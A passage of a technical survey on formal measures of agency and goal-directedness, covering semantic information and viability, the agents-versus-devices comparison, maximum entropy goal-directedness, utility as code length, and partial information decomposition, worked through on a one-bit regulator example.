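*Semantic Information in MC* (Brand, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the information a system needs as the smallest amount of transfer entropy that keeps viability at or above $1-\varepsilon$ times its normal level. It sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.1, which allows viability to fall by up to 10%. The simulated bacterium lives on a $10 \times 10$ grid and counts up to nine nutrients in its immediate neighbourhood. It swims straight on if the count has not fallen, and otherwise turns at random. The source of the nutrients keeps moving, and the bacterium loses weight at every step and dies after 20 steps without food. Viability is the share of 20,000 simulated bacteria still alive.

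Brand and colleagues scrambled the bacterium's information by limiting how high it could count. When the source released one nutrient per step, a bacterium that could count to three had essentially all the information it needed. With two or three nutrients per step, it needed to count to four, because it would reach a lower limit too often to detect whether the concentration was rising. Survival rose roughly in proportion to transfer entropy in the poorest environment but levelled off in richer ones. Neither of the controls, a dead bacterium and one fixed in place, correlated significantly with the nutrients. The numbers of bits are approximate because, to make the calculation possible, Brand and colleagues represented a grid with many nutrients as a mixture of grids with one nutrient each.

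Larger systems require bigger compromises. In *Exo-Daisy World*, Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank (2024) apply the theory to a planet where black and white daisies regulate the temperature by absorbing or reflecting starlight. Viability is the share of the habitable area that daisies cover. They omit the scrambling step, which separates useful information from useless information, because it would take too much computation. Instead, they study how the correlations between daisies and planet change as the star brightens.

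According to Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, similar thresholds appear in networks of coupled oscillators, where they depend on how the network is connected. The experiments they describe, such as growing self-copying molecules in a reactor under changing light, are still proposals.

They also connect the theory to an older result about populations in changing environments. Suppose each organism is suited to one of two equally common environments and leaves no offspring in the other. Without a cue, the population grows fastest in the long run if half its members prepare for each environment. If every organism receives the same cue, as accurate as the regulator's sensor, and 90% prepare for the environment it indicates, the growth rate rises by 0.531 doublings per generation. In this special case, the value of the information, measured by this increase, equals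 the mutual information between the cue and the environment in bits.

### What counts as surviving

Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose negative entropy as their viability function partly because it connects to the physics of heat and work, and partly because a high-entropy system is unlikely to be alive. They cite an estimate that only about one in $2^{46{,}000{,}000}$ arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium is a living one. If a system has $N$ possible states and only $K$ of them are viable, where $K$ is much smaller than $N$, then approximately

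$$P(\text{viable}) \le \frac{\log_2 N - H(M)}{\log_2 N - \log_2 K}.$$

With $2^{100}$ states of which $2^{10}$ are viable, a system whose entropy is 55 bits can be viable at most about half the time.

The bound doesn't work in reverse, because a system that is almost certain to be dead can also have low entropy. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this, and add that low entropy doesn't show that a system has kept its identity, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. They discuss two main alternatives. The first, the probability of being in a specified set of viable states, is the most natural choice, but nobody can list those states for a real organism. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from thermal equilibrium, which measures how much work one could extract from the system. It is undefined for many systems sustained by a constant flow of energy, because they have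 no equilibrium to compare with. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) uses similar functions to relate an agent's survival to how well it computes its next action.

Distance from equilibrium also seems a poor test of life, because a fresh corpse is still far from equilibrium. In *Viability Space Decomposition*, McShaffrey and Beer (2026) point out that an organism dies long before it reaches equilibrium with its surroundings. They define death as the moment when a system leaves the region of states in which it can exist, and they separate starting states that let an organism survive indefinitely from those that eventually lead to death.

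That distinction matters for the choice of horizon. In the example with five locations, nobody has starved by the fourth step, so scrambling has not yet caused any deaths. By the tenth step, nearly every agent has starved, scrambled or not, because the world contains only one meal. The information is therefore very valuable when measured at step five, but has little or no value when measured at step four or ten. Kolchinsky and Wolpert recommend a horizon over which information can affect survival, which for humans is somewhere between a tenth of a second and a century. Using expected lifetime instead, as the forager study does, removes the need to pick a single moment.

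Accounts differ on whether the scientist or the system defines viability. In 2018, Kolchinsky and Wolpert said that the scientist analysing the system chooses the viability function from outside. Sowinski and colleagues, including Kolchinsky, called viability "endogenously defined" in 2023, and Bartlett and colleagues, also including Kolchinsky, described it as emerging from the system's own dynamics. The 2018 description fits the practice better, because the researchers chose to measure viability by lifetime rather than entropy or population size, even though the dynamics determine how long a forager lives.

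Kolchinsky and Wolpert defend the choice of a viability function as more constrained than the choice of a goal, because a viability function has to make sense for a rock, a person and a galaxy alike, and could perhaps eventually be derived from the states a system tends towards.

### Searching for systems that need information

The theory so far takes the boundary, the horizon and the starting distribution as given. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose searching instead for the choices that maximise semantic information. The more semantic information a system had, the more it would count as an autonomous agent, and the search would identify the agents in an unlabelled world. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave open whether to maximise the amount of information, its value or the thermodynamic multiplier.

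Choosing the best starting distribution makes a difference for the rewired regulator. If viability is the probability that $X = 0$, the regulator's information is most valuable when the sensor always reads the opposite of the disturbance, and the device then always succeeds. It is better described as a regulator suited to an inverted sensor than as a bad regulator.

The search would take a lot of computation. The four variables in *Exo-Daisy World* can be divided between system and environment in 14 ways, and 50 variables could be divided in about $10^{15}$ ways. For each division, the search has to try every way of merging the environment's states, and the number of ways grows as quickly as the number of partitions in Biehl's method. The theory also assumes that the division stays fixed until the horizon, so it can't yet follow a system that grows.

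Either side of a division can also be treated as the system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue that their measure handles this correctly, because a bacterium has semantic information about the liquid around it, but they expect the liquid to have none about the bacterium. That would be an advantage over the proposal based on plasticity and empowerment, which would count both as agents.

When viability is defined as negative entropy, however, the environment can also count as needing information. In the example with five locations, if the agent knows where the food is, the food is always gone after five steps, because the agent has eaten it or, rarely, because it spoiled first. The environment's final entropy is therefore zero. If we scramble the agent's knowledge, the food survives at one end or the other 24% of the time, and the entropy is 1.03 bits. The environment therefore "needs" its correlation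 with the agent to stay in a low-entropy state. A search could avoid this result only by using a viability function that doesn't assign higher viability to an environment for being predictable, and choosing that function would already require some idea of which things can live or die.

### Agents with other ends

A worker bee that detects an intruder near the hive may sting it and die. Information about the intruder shortens the bee's life, so its value is negative, much as it is for the agent that walks away from food. The same information can be valuable if the whole colony is treated as the system. A salmon that finds its way back to its home river dies after spawning, and in this case the viability function needs to change. Bartlett and colleagues list growth and replication alongside survival as organisms' own goals, and a viability function based on offspring would assign positive value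 to the information the salmon uses to navigate.

Neither remedy helps with a chess program. Its moves depend closely on its opponent's, but if it keeps running whether it wins or loses, scrambling its view of the board doesn't affect its survival, so it has no semantic information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reply to such cases that a system must almost always exist to achieve anything else, so viability is the minimal part of nearly every goal. That is a good reason to expect agents to protect themselves when their survival is at stake, but it doesn't help to measure what they do when it isn't.

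Some later work relaxes the requirement of survival. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) counts information that a system needs "to achieve its goal or maintain its existence", and uses the theory to study how effective a drug is. Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, keeps the idea of semantic information but makes viability less central. If survival isn't the criterion, there must be another way to decide which outcomes matter, such as finding the goal that best predicts what the system does.

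## Measuring goal-directedness by how well a goal predicts behaviour

Anyone who assumes that a chess program is trying to win can predict that it will capture an undefended queen, without knowing anything about its code. The prediction works even though winning makes no difference to the program's survival. In this sense, a system is goal-directed to the degree that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues a goal.

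### The intentional stance

The idea comes from Dennett, who contrasted two strategies of prediction. The physical stance predicts a system's behaviour from the laws of physics and the system's material make-up. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent and predicts what it would do given its supposed beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) goes through three of his examples. Newton's laws are the better tool for a falling stone, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. The intentional stance suits the neural network that proposed moves for the Go program AlphaGo, even though the network only reacts to the board. Its goal is just to win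 at Go, whereas a mechanical description would be a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers.

According to *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), the intentional stance is a perspective that an observer can choose to take, not a property of the system. A system passes the consistency test in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* only if its physical states change as beliefs would under Bayes' rule and its actions are the best ones given those beliefs. The test gives a yes or no answer, so to get a number we have to specify what behaviour a goal predicts and which other prediction it must outperform.

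### Agents and devices

For Orseau and colleagues, the rival is a mechanism. They observe a system's inputs $x$ and outputs $y$ over $T$ steps and compare two classes of model. A device is any function from the history so far to probabilities for the next output. An agent has a utility function and picks outputs that serve it. Each class predicts by a weighted average over its members. For devices, with weights $w_d$ that add up to 1, this is

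$$M_d(y_{1:T} \mid x_{1:T}) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y_{1:T} \mid x_{1:T}),$$

and $M_g$ is the same average over agents with different goals. If each class starts with a probability of one half, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x,y) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

Predicting behaviour from a goal also requires a theory of how well the agent pursues it. Orseau and colleagues work out the best actions for each goal and assume that the agent takes one of them with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$. They then average over all error rates $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1.

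They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds to its last move and to what is in front of it, which gives 24 situations and about $10^{14}$ possible rules. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons. The table shows the number of bits needed to encode the triangle's moves under each class, converted from the natural logarithms in the paper. A class that needs fewer bits predicts the moves better.

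| Path | Device (bits) | Agent (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Turning whenever a wall is in front | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| 100 random moves | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The straight path favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The slow path to the blue balloon still favours an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach and few simple rules would get there. The path that changes direction favours an agent only if the model lets agents change their minds. Without that option, the agent class needs 132.9 bits, more than the device class needs.

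The random path shows a weakness in comparing only two classes. There are four possible moves, so a model that treats each move as a roll of a fair four-sided die would encode 100 of them in 200 bits, fewer than either class needs. Neither class explains the path well, but the formula divides all the probability between them, so the device class still gets a probability of 92%.

We can make the same comparison for the one-bit regulator, with the sensor reading as the input and the action as the output. Suppose it runs for 100 steps and each reading occurs 50 times. The agents have the goal $X = 0$ or the goal $X = 1$. As in the grid experiment, the devices have a separate unknown probability of each action for each reading. The regulator copies every reading. This behaviour has a probability of 1/101 under the agent class and $1/51^2 = 1/2601$ under the device class, so the probability that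 the regulator is an agent is 96%. But the agent class is favoured only because it has one unknown probability instead of two. If we let devices follow one of four fixed rules (copy, invert, always 0 or always 1) with a single error rate, the probability falls to 67%, and further observation doesn't change it. This is reasonable for something so like a thermostat, but the drop from 96% shows that the result depends on how we describe devices.

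Orseau and colleagues consider a more principled device class that contains every computer program, with less weight on longer ones. Some of these programs plan towards goals, so the device class can imitate any agent by using a planner, which adds a fixed number of bits to the program's length. No behaviour, however purposeful, can therefore favour the agent class by more than that number of bits. Penalising programs for their running time increases the penalty for imitating an agent. However, because agents are not penalised for the time they spend planning, almost everything may then look like an agent, and Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising goals more heavily to compensate.

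### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use random action as the rival instead of a mechanism, the same baseline that we used for the regulator's optimisation power. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), requires a causal model of how decisions affect outcomes. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The calculation has four steps:

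1. Choose the decisions $D$, the variables they can depend on, and a utility function $U$.
2. For each average utility that some policy could attain, find the most random policy that attains it, meaning the one with the highest entropy.
3. Collect these policies into a set $\Pi_U$. It describes how agents with this goal would behave at every level of competence.
4. Find the member of $\Pi_U$ that best predicts the system's actual policy $\pi$, and measure how much better it predicts than uniformly random action does.

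In symbols,

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} E_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log_2 \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{pa}_D) - \log_2 \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right],$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_D$ stands for the variables on which a decision can depend and $|D|$ for the number of options. Choosing the most random policy keeps the prediction from assuming anything except the goal and the level of competence. For a single decision $a$ in situation $s$, these policies have the form

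$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta E[U \mid a,s]}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta E[U \mid a',s]}}.$$

The number $\beta$ is the agent's rationality. At $\beta = 0$ the agent acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best action more reliably.

For the regulator, let $U$ be 1 when $X = 0$ and 0 otherwise. An agent with this goal and unlimited rationality always follows its sensor, and so does the regulator. The goal therefore predicts every action with certainty, whereas random guessing has a log loss of 1 bit per action, so the regulator scores 1 bit per decision. A variant that follows its sensor only 80% of the time scores $1 - 0.722 = 0.278$ bits. MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse that can walk towards or away from some cheese. The mouse scores 0.69 nats if it always goes to the cheese and 0.19 nats if it goes there 80% of the time, which are the same two values in different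 units.

MEG is at least 0, which is the score for random action, and at most the sum of $\log_2 |D|$ over all decisions. It is always zero for outcomes that the decisions can't affect. So in the alternative world where $X$ is independent noise, the action has no goal-directedness towards $X$, even though the record is identical.

The maximum score depends on which actions we count as possible. If the regulator had a third action that always failed, and never took it, its score would rise from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. The score also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The 1-bit score treats the sensor as part of the surroundings, so the decision depends on the sensor's reading. Even if the sensor were wrong 49.9% of the time, the score would stay at 1 bit, because following the sensor would still be the unique best policy. At exactly 50%, the score would drop to zero. If we put the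 sensor inside the system, the decision depends on the disturbance, which the regulator matches nine times in ten. Its score is then 0.531 bits and falls smoothly as the sensor gets less accurate.

### Acting against the goal

The rewired regulator, which always does the opposite of its sensor reading, also scores 1 bit for the goal $X = 0$. The set $\Pi_U$ includes policies with negative $\beta$, which favour the worst actions, and these predict the rewired regulator perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because they see MEG as measuring how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident, and failing nine times in ten is as unlikely by accident as succeeding nine times in ten. Someone who wants to detect sabotage would want such a system to score highly.

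They also offer a signed version of the score, which is negative when the system does worse than random action. The rewired regulator scores $-1$ bit on it. The signed version seems to me the better default for a known goal, since we don't ordinarily say that someone pursues a thing they systematically avoid.

When the goal is unknown, the sign is less of a problem. One chooses target variables and takes the highest MEG across all utility functions defined on them. For the target $X$, the only possible preferences are for 0, for 1, or for neither. The rewired regulator then counts as an ordinary agent that prefers 1. The table compares these versions on five devices.

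| Device | Goal $X=0$ (bits) | Goal $X=0$, signed (bits) | Any goal about $D$ and $X$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rewired regulator | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Follows sensor 80% of the time | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| Random action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action stuck at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### Finding the score in larger problems

With many decisions, nobody can list every policy. MacDermott and colleagues give an algorithm for Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a given $\beta$, it works backwards from the last step. The value of an action $d$ in state $s$ is

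$$Q_t(d \mid s) = E\left[U_t + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \sum_{d'} e^{\beta Q_{t+1}(d' \mid s')}\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state, and at the last step the value is just the expected utility. The model agent then chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q_t}$.

To find the best $\beta$, the algorithm compares the average utility of the real system with that of the model agent, raising $\beta$ if the real system does better and lowering it if the real system does worse. This always leads to the best prediction, because prediction accuracy has no local maxima below the best one. The variant that follows its sensor 80% of the time succeeds in 74% of steps. A model agent with $\beta = 0$ succeeds in 50%, so the algorithm raises $\beta$ until the model also succeeds in 74%, at $\beta = 1.73$.

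When the goal is unknown, a neural network represents the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters along with $\beta$. This search can stop at a local maximum that isn't the global one, so its result is a lower bound on the true score.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the known-goal and unknown-goal versions of the measure on CliffWorld, a $4 \times 10$ grid in which an agent starts at the top left and tries to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row. Three times in ten, wind carries the agent one square further up than it intended. In one experiment, they lengthened the goal region from one square to four and scored the optimal policy for each length. With the goal known, the scores were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 nats. A general fall is expected because more policies do well when the target is larger, so doing well is weaker evidence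 of a goal. With the goal unknown, the scores stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. The optimal policy headed for the nearest goal squares even when the region was long, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the real one. For the one-square region, the unknown-goal score of 34.3 was lower than the known-goal score of 37.8. If the network could represent the real goal, the search must have missed it, which is possible because the search gives only a lower bound on the true score.

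In the other experiment, policies replaced their best actions with others at a rate $\varepsilon$. The known-goal score was only 2.4 when $\varepsilon$ was 0.1, and 0.2 when it was 0.5. These scores were probably low because MEG assumes that an agent makes harmful mistakes rarely and harmless ones often, whereas these policies were as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else. When the goal was unknown, the policy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ scored 26.1, so some other utility function predicted its behaviour far better than the reward it was designed to pursue.

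### Near goals and far goals

MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision can affect a target only through some intermediate variables, it is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. This makes precise Wentworth's objection to his own account of optimisation at a distance, that we can always convert a faraway goal into a nearby one. An agent that is goal-directed about next week is therefore also goal-directed about tomorrow, so we don't have to look far into the future for evidence.

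However, MEG doesn't fade with distance the way an agent's influence does. When the regulator's result passes through ten unreliable relays, the last relay reads 0 only 54% of the time. Following the sensor is still the single best way to make it read 0, so the regulator's MEG towards the last relay is the full 1 bit.

MEG also can't detect whether a system would adapt if the world changed. The regulator keeps the same rule when we reverse the effect of its actions, so it fails Kenton and colleagues' test, but it still scores the full 1 bit for $X = 0$. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that scoring systems under interventions, as that test does, might separate real goals from ones that happen to fit the usual conditions. But Kenton and colleagues' test requires someone to label some variables as mechanisms. It finds an agent in the mouse and cheese example only if the model has those labels,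 while MEG gives the same score with or without them.

### Utilities as code lengths

MEG measures how many bits a goal saves when we record a system's actions. Recording 100 actions of the regulator takes 100 bits without a goal. With the goal and the sensor readings, it takes no bits for the regulator and 72.2 bits for the variant that follows its sensor 80% of the time. One can also measure bits on the side of outcomes, as John Wentworth does in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021). He begins by turning a utility function $u$ into a probability distribution over outcomes:

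$$q(x) = \frac{2^{\alpha u(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x 2^{\alpha u(x)}, \quad \alpha > 0.$$

The best code for $q$ uses $-\log_2 q(x) = \log_2 Z - \alpha u(x)$ bits for outcome $x$, so better outcomes get shorter codes. If outcomes actually follow a distribution $p$, the average length is

$$\log_2 Z - \alpha E_p[u] = H(p) + D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The left-hand side shows that maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the average code length. The right-hand side splits this aim into making the world predictable and making it resemble the model $q$.

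For the regulator, with success worth 1, failure worth 0 and $\alpha = 1$, $q$ gives success a probability of 2/3, so a success takes 0.585 bits to record and a failure takes 1.585. The regulator's results average 0.685 bits, compared with 1.085 for random action and 1.485 for the rewired regulator. These differences still grow with the scale of the utilities, so setting $\alpha = 3$ raises the regulator's saving over random action from 0.4 bits to 1.2.

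Matching the model $q$ is also not enough by itself. A device that succeeded exactly two thirds of the time would match $q$, but its results would take 0.918 bits to record, more than the regulator's. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* notes that the aim reduces to matching $q$ only when the entropy is constant, and shows how to keep it constant by adding extra variables to the description of the world.

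A commenter objected that optimisation may hardly compress anything. If a world has $2^{100}$ states and someone likes a random three quarters of them, reaching a liked state reduces the description from 100 bits to 99.58. The example shows that "compression" can be a misleading word for satisfying an undemanding goal, though it doesn't refute the equivalence. Other commenters asked about goals without an upper limit, such as making as many paperclips as possible. $Z$ can then be infinite, and every outcome needs infinitely many bits. Wentworth replied that we can still compare two outcomes by how many more bits one needs than the other.

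The equivalence holds for every utility function, so we can't use it to choose which one to attribute to a system. To choose one, we need a way to exclude goals that fit too easily.

### Goals that fit any behaviour

Any behaviour fits some goal, as Abel and colleagues noted. For example, a utility function can give 1 to exactly what the system does and 0 to everything else. MEG excludes such goals by leaving the system's actions out of the target variables. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy would otherwise be maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little.

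Leaving out the actions isn't always enough, as the last row of the regulator table shows. The device whose action is stuck at 0 scores 0 bits for any goal about $X$ alone. But if the target includes both $D$ and $X$, they determine the action, and the device perfectly pursues the goal of making $X$ equal $D$, so it scores 1 bit, the same as the regulator.

MacDermott and colleagues mention a penalty for complex utility functions as an alternative. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, built a measure around such a penalty. It asks how often a randomly chosen policy would achieve the goal at least as well as the system does, then subtracts the cost of stating the goal:

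$$g(\pi) = \max_{U,\zeta}\left[-\log_2 \Pr_{\pi'}\big(E_\zeta[U \mid \pi'] \ge E_\zeta[U \mid \pi]\big) - K(U) - K(\zeta)\right].$$

Here $\zeta$ stands for the system's supposed beliefs about its environment, and $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest description. The random policy $\pi'$ comes from a program whose bits are chosen by coin tosses, so each extra bit halves a program's probability. Kosoy first stated the measure in terms of the shortest policy that does as well as the system. Kosoy also noted that, for a fixed goal and fixed beliefs, the measure is essentially Yudkowsky's optimisation power with policies in place of outcomes.

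Suppose a device answers according to a table of 1,000 random bits. A utility function that rewards exactly those answers makes the device look exceptional, since a random program would match it about once in $2^{1000}$ tries. But stating that utility function also takes about 1,000 bits, so the device scores roughly zero. To score highly, a system has to behave in a way that is rare among random programs and serves a goal that can be stated briefly.

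How random policies are drawn matters as much as the penalty. A larger version of the regulator might copy an 8-bit sensor reading to an 8-bit action. If random policies were tables with each entry chosen at random, only one in $2^{2048}$ would copy every reading, so the device would score as highly agentic. If they were randomly written programs, copying would be common because "output the input" is a short program, and the device would score almost nothing. MEG has the same problem as the random tables because it compares the device with random action, which any reliable copying beats. Kosoy's measure, like *Agents and Devices*, allows for simple mechanisms that could explain the behaviour before attributing it to a goal.

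If only length counts, though, even very effective behaviour needn't be rare. A short program can find the best policy for a goal by trying every possibility, however long that takes, so the shortest good policy is never much longer than the description of the goal and the beliefs. Kosoy therefore also proposed a version that penalises the use of computing time and memory.

### In the eye of the beholder

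Every measure here depends on somebody's list of possible goals and rival explanations. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They see a score as describing the relation between a system and a modelling framework rather than a hidden property of the system.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples concern goals that a system can't affect. If the grid contains no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese behaves no differently from one that wanders at random. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every route is equally good. MEG gives such a mouse zero, because a goal that every policy serves equally well doesn't help predict behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard partly acknowledge this, but they worry that the mouse counts as perfectly goal-directed because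 everything it does is optimal.

A system may pursue a goal it is too weak to achieve. Behaviour alone can't distinguish weak motivation from weak ability, and MEG gives both a low score. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a test that tries to distinguish the two in language models. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, the test first estimates a model's capabilities in controlled settings, then works out the best behaviour those capabilities allow and measures how fully the model uses them for a task.

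A harder problem is how finely to describe the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece, any cheese, cheese right now, or just to stop being hungry. All of these goals predict the same run, so they get the same score. Experiments can separate some of them, for example by offering a different food, but one can always describe the goal in finer detail than the experiments have tested.

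Other agents make the calculation harder too. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese, and the first sees the second walk away from it. The second mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and working out which requires a model of what it thinks the first mouse will do. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that such mutual modelling quickly makes the calculation intractable. Holding the second mouse's policy fixed and treating it as part of the environment avoids this problem, but the resulting score applies only to that opponent.

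Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem either, because the same goal can have many physical implementations and part of it may lie outside the system. A mouse, for example, may find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese at all. They also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, but concede that the failure may be due to the classifiers. The experiment is also weak evidence about what one could find in the activity of a larger network, since it tested the raw weights of very simple ones.

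*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also questions whether one can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle, since a system generally has many interpretations as an agent. This is a serious objection to a verdict of "agent" or "not an agent", but less serious for a score stated with its assumptions. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective and their definition relative, and MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Once we fix the target $X$ and use random action as the comparison, anyone can check the regulator's score of 1 bit, its less reliable variant's 0.278 and the stuck device's 0.

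Rajcic and Søgaard anticipate this reply. They are open to using the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their modelling assumptions prominently and apply the measures only in suitable settings. They themselves propose simulating agents in realistic environments and observing features such as persistence, without attributing goals. But behaviour counts as persistent only if it keeps returning to something after a disturbance, and researchers still have to choose which variable to watch for that return.

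## Correcting for redundancy

Whichever variables a researcher watches, several of them may carry the same information. Both of a person's eyes register an approaching car, for example, and many neurons then carry the signal. This redundancy can distort a measure of agency in either direction. Adding up the information in each variable counts the same bits more than once, but testing the variables one at a time can make all of them look useless. (Redundancy is also why Zarncke's clustering merged identical solar panels into one agent.)

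Suppose the one-bit regulator has two sensors, $S_1$ and $S_2$, which each misread the disturbance one time in ten, independently of each other. Each carries 0.531 bits about $D$. The readings agree on 82% of steps, and the agreed value is then right 98.8% of the time, which leaves 0.095 bits of uncertainty. On the other 18% of steps they disagree, and $D$ could equally well be 0 or 1. So

$$I(D;S_1,S_2) = 1 - (0.82 \times 0.095 + 0.18 \times 1) = 0.742 \text{ bits}.$$

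Adding the two sensors' separate information gives 1.062 bits, which is more than the 0.742 bits they give together. Counting only what each sensor adds to the other gives $0.742 - 0.531 = 0.211$ bits each, or 0.422 in total, which is too little. If $S_2$ were an exact copy of $S_1$, this second method would give zero for both.

Measures that condition on a system's history can undercount in the same way, as with the clock that ran in step with its surroundings. In *From Prediction to Self* (2026), an action has consequences if $I(O_{t+1};A_t \mid H_t) > 0$, where $O_{t+1}$ is the next observation and $H_t$ is the history so far. For the regulator, this information is zero if the history includes the sensor reading that the action copies. The paper also describes a test that forces the action to zero, which would reveal the action's effect.

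### Partial information decomposition

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced the general form of the four-part division that Krakauer and colleagues apply to a system and its surroundings. It covers the information that any set of sources provides about a target. For two sources, we write $R$ for the shared information, or redundancy, $U_1$ and $U_2$ for the information unique to each source, and $C$ for the complementary information, or synergy. Two letters containing the same message are redundant. An encrypted letter and a second letter containing the key are synergistic, because neither reveals the message alone. For the regulator's sensors, the parts must satisfy

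$$I(D;S_1) = R + U_1, \qquad I(D;S_2) = R + U_2, \qquad I(D;S_1,S_2) = R + U_1 + U_2 + C.$$

These are three equations with four unknowns, so ordinary information theory fixes only the difference $R - C$, which is 0.320 bits here. To find the parts themselves, one has to define redundancy. Williams and Beer start with how much a source tells us, on average, about one particular value $d$ of the target:

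$$I(D=d;S_i) = \sum_s p(s \mid d)\log_2\frac{p(d \mid s)}{p(d)}.$$

For each value of the target, they take the source that provides the least information, and then they average over the values:

$$I_{\min} = \sum_d p(d)\,\min_i I(D=d;S_i).$$

Each of the regulator's sensors provides $0.9\log_2 1.8 + 0.1\log_2 0.2 = 0.531$ bits about either value of $D$. The redundancy is therefore 0.531 bits, neither sensor has any unique information, and the remaining 0.211 bits are synergy. The synergy comes from comparing the readings, which lets us judge how reliable they are.

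These 0.211 bits don't help the regulator succeed more often. When the sensors disagree, it can only guess, so it still succeeds on 90% of steps. The extra information would be useful if the device could skip a step whenever its sensors disagreed, since it would then be right on 98.8% of the steps on which it acted.

### Two independent bits

*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (Harder, Salge and Polani, 2012) objects that $I_{\min}$ compares amounts of information without checking whether their content is the same. Suppose one perfect sensor detects whether it is light and another detects whether food is present. The two facts are independent, and each is equally likely to be true or false. The target is the pair of facts, so it has four equally likely values. Either sensor alone raises the probability of the actual value from 1/4 to 1/2, which is 1 bit of information. $I_{\min}$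 therefore gives 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information. A system that senses two unrelated features would look as if its sensors duplicated each other.

Harder and colleagues add an identity axiom, which requires that when the target is just a copy of the two sources, their redundancy equals the mutual information between them, which is zero here. Their measure satisfies the axiom by comparing beliefs. Learning that it is light changes our beliefs about the pair of facts, and the measure finds the closest match to these new beliefs among mixtures of the beliefs we would hold after each possible food sensor reading. The closest mixture here is what we believed before reading either sensor, so the two sensors share no information about the pair.

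Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, instead ask whether a source would ever be useful for making a decision. A source has unique information if there is some choice, with some set of rewards, for which it gives a higher expected reward than the other source does. The light sensor has unique information because it is better for betting on whether it is light. To put a number on this, Bertschinger and colleagues consider every joint distribution $Q$ that leaves each source's own relationship with the target unchanged, and define

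$$U_1 = \min_Q I_Q(D;S_1 \mid S_2).$$

For the regulator, the two sensors err on exactly the same steps under one permitted $Q$. $S_1$ then adds nothing to $S_2$, so the unique information of $S_1$ is zero, and the split is the same as Williams and Beer's.

Critics say that this method overestimates redundancy because it introduces artificial correlations between the sources. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) reports this criticism, counts at least 19 approaches to the decomposition, and finds no consensus on which is best. Some of these approaches allow negative terms, on the grounds that a source can misinform. In Conor Finn and Joseph Lizier's measure, each reading of the regulator's sensors has a surprise of 1 bit if we don't know $D$. If we do know $D$, the surprise is 0.152 bits for a correct reading and 3.322 bits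 for a mistaken one. The measure takes the smaller of the two sensors' surprises at each step, both with and without knowledge of $D$, and averages each over all steps. It then subtracts the average with $D$ known from the average with $D$ unknown. This gives 0.816 bits of redundancy, more than either sensor carries, so each sensor's unique information is $-0.285$ bits.

The table compares the redundancy that four measures find in three pairs of sensors, in bits.

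| Measure | One sensor and its copy | Independent errors | Light and food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | 0.531 | 0.531 | 1 |
| Harder and colleagues | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Bertschinger and colleagues | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Finn and Lizier | 0.531 | 0.816 | 1 |

### Why nobody agrees on a measure

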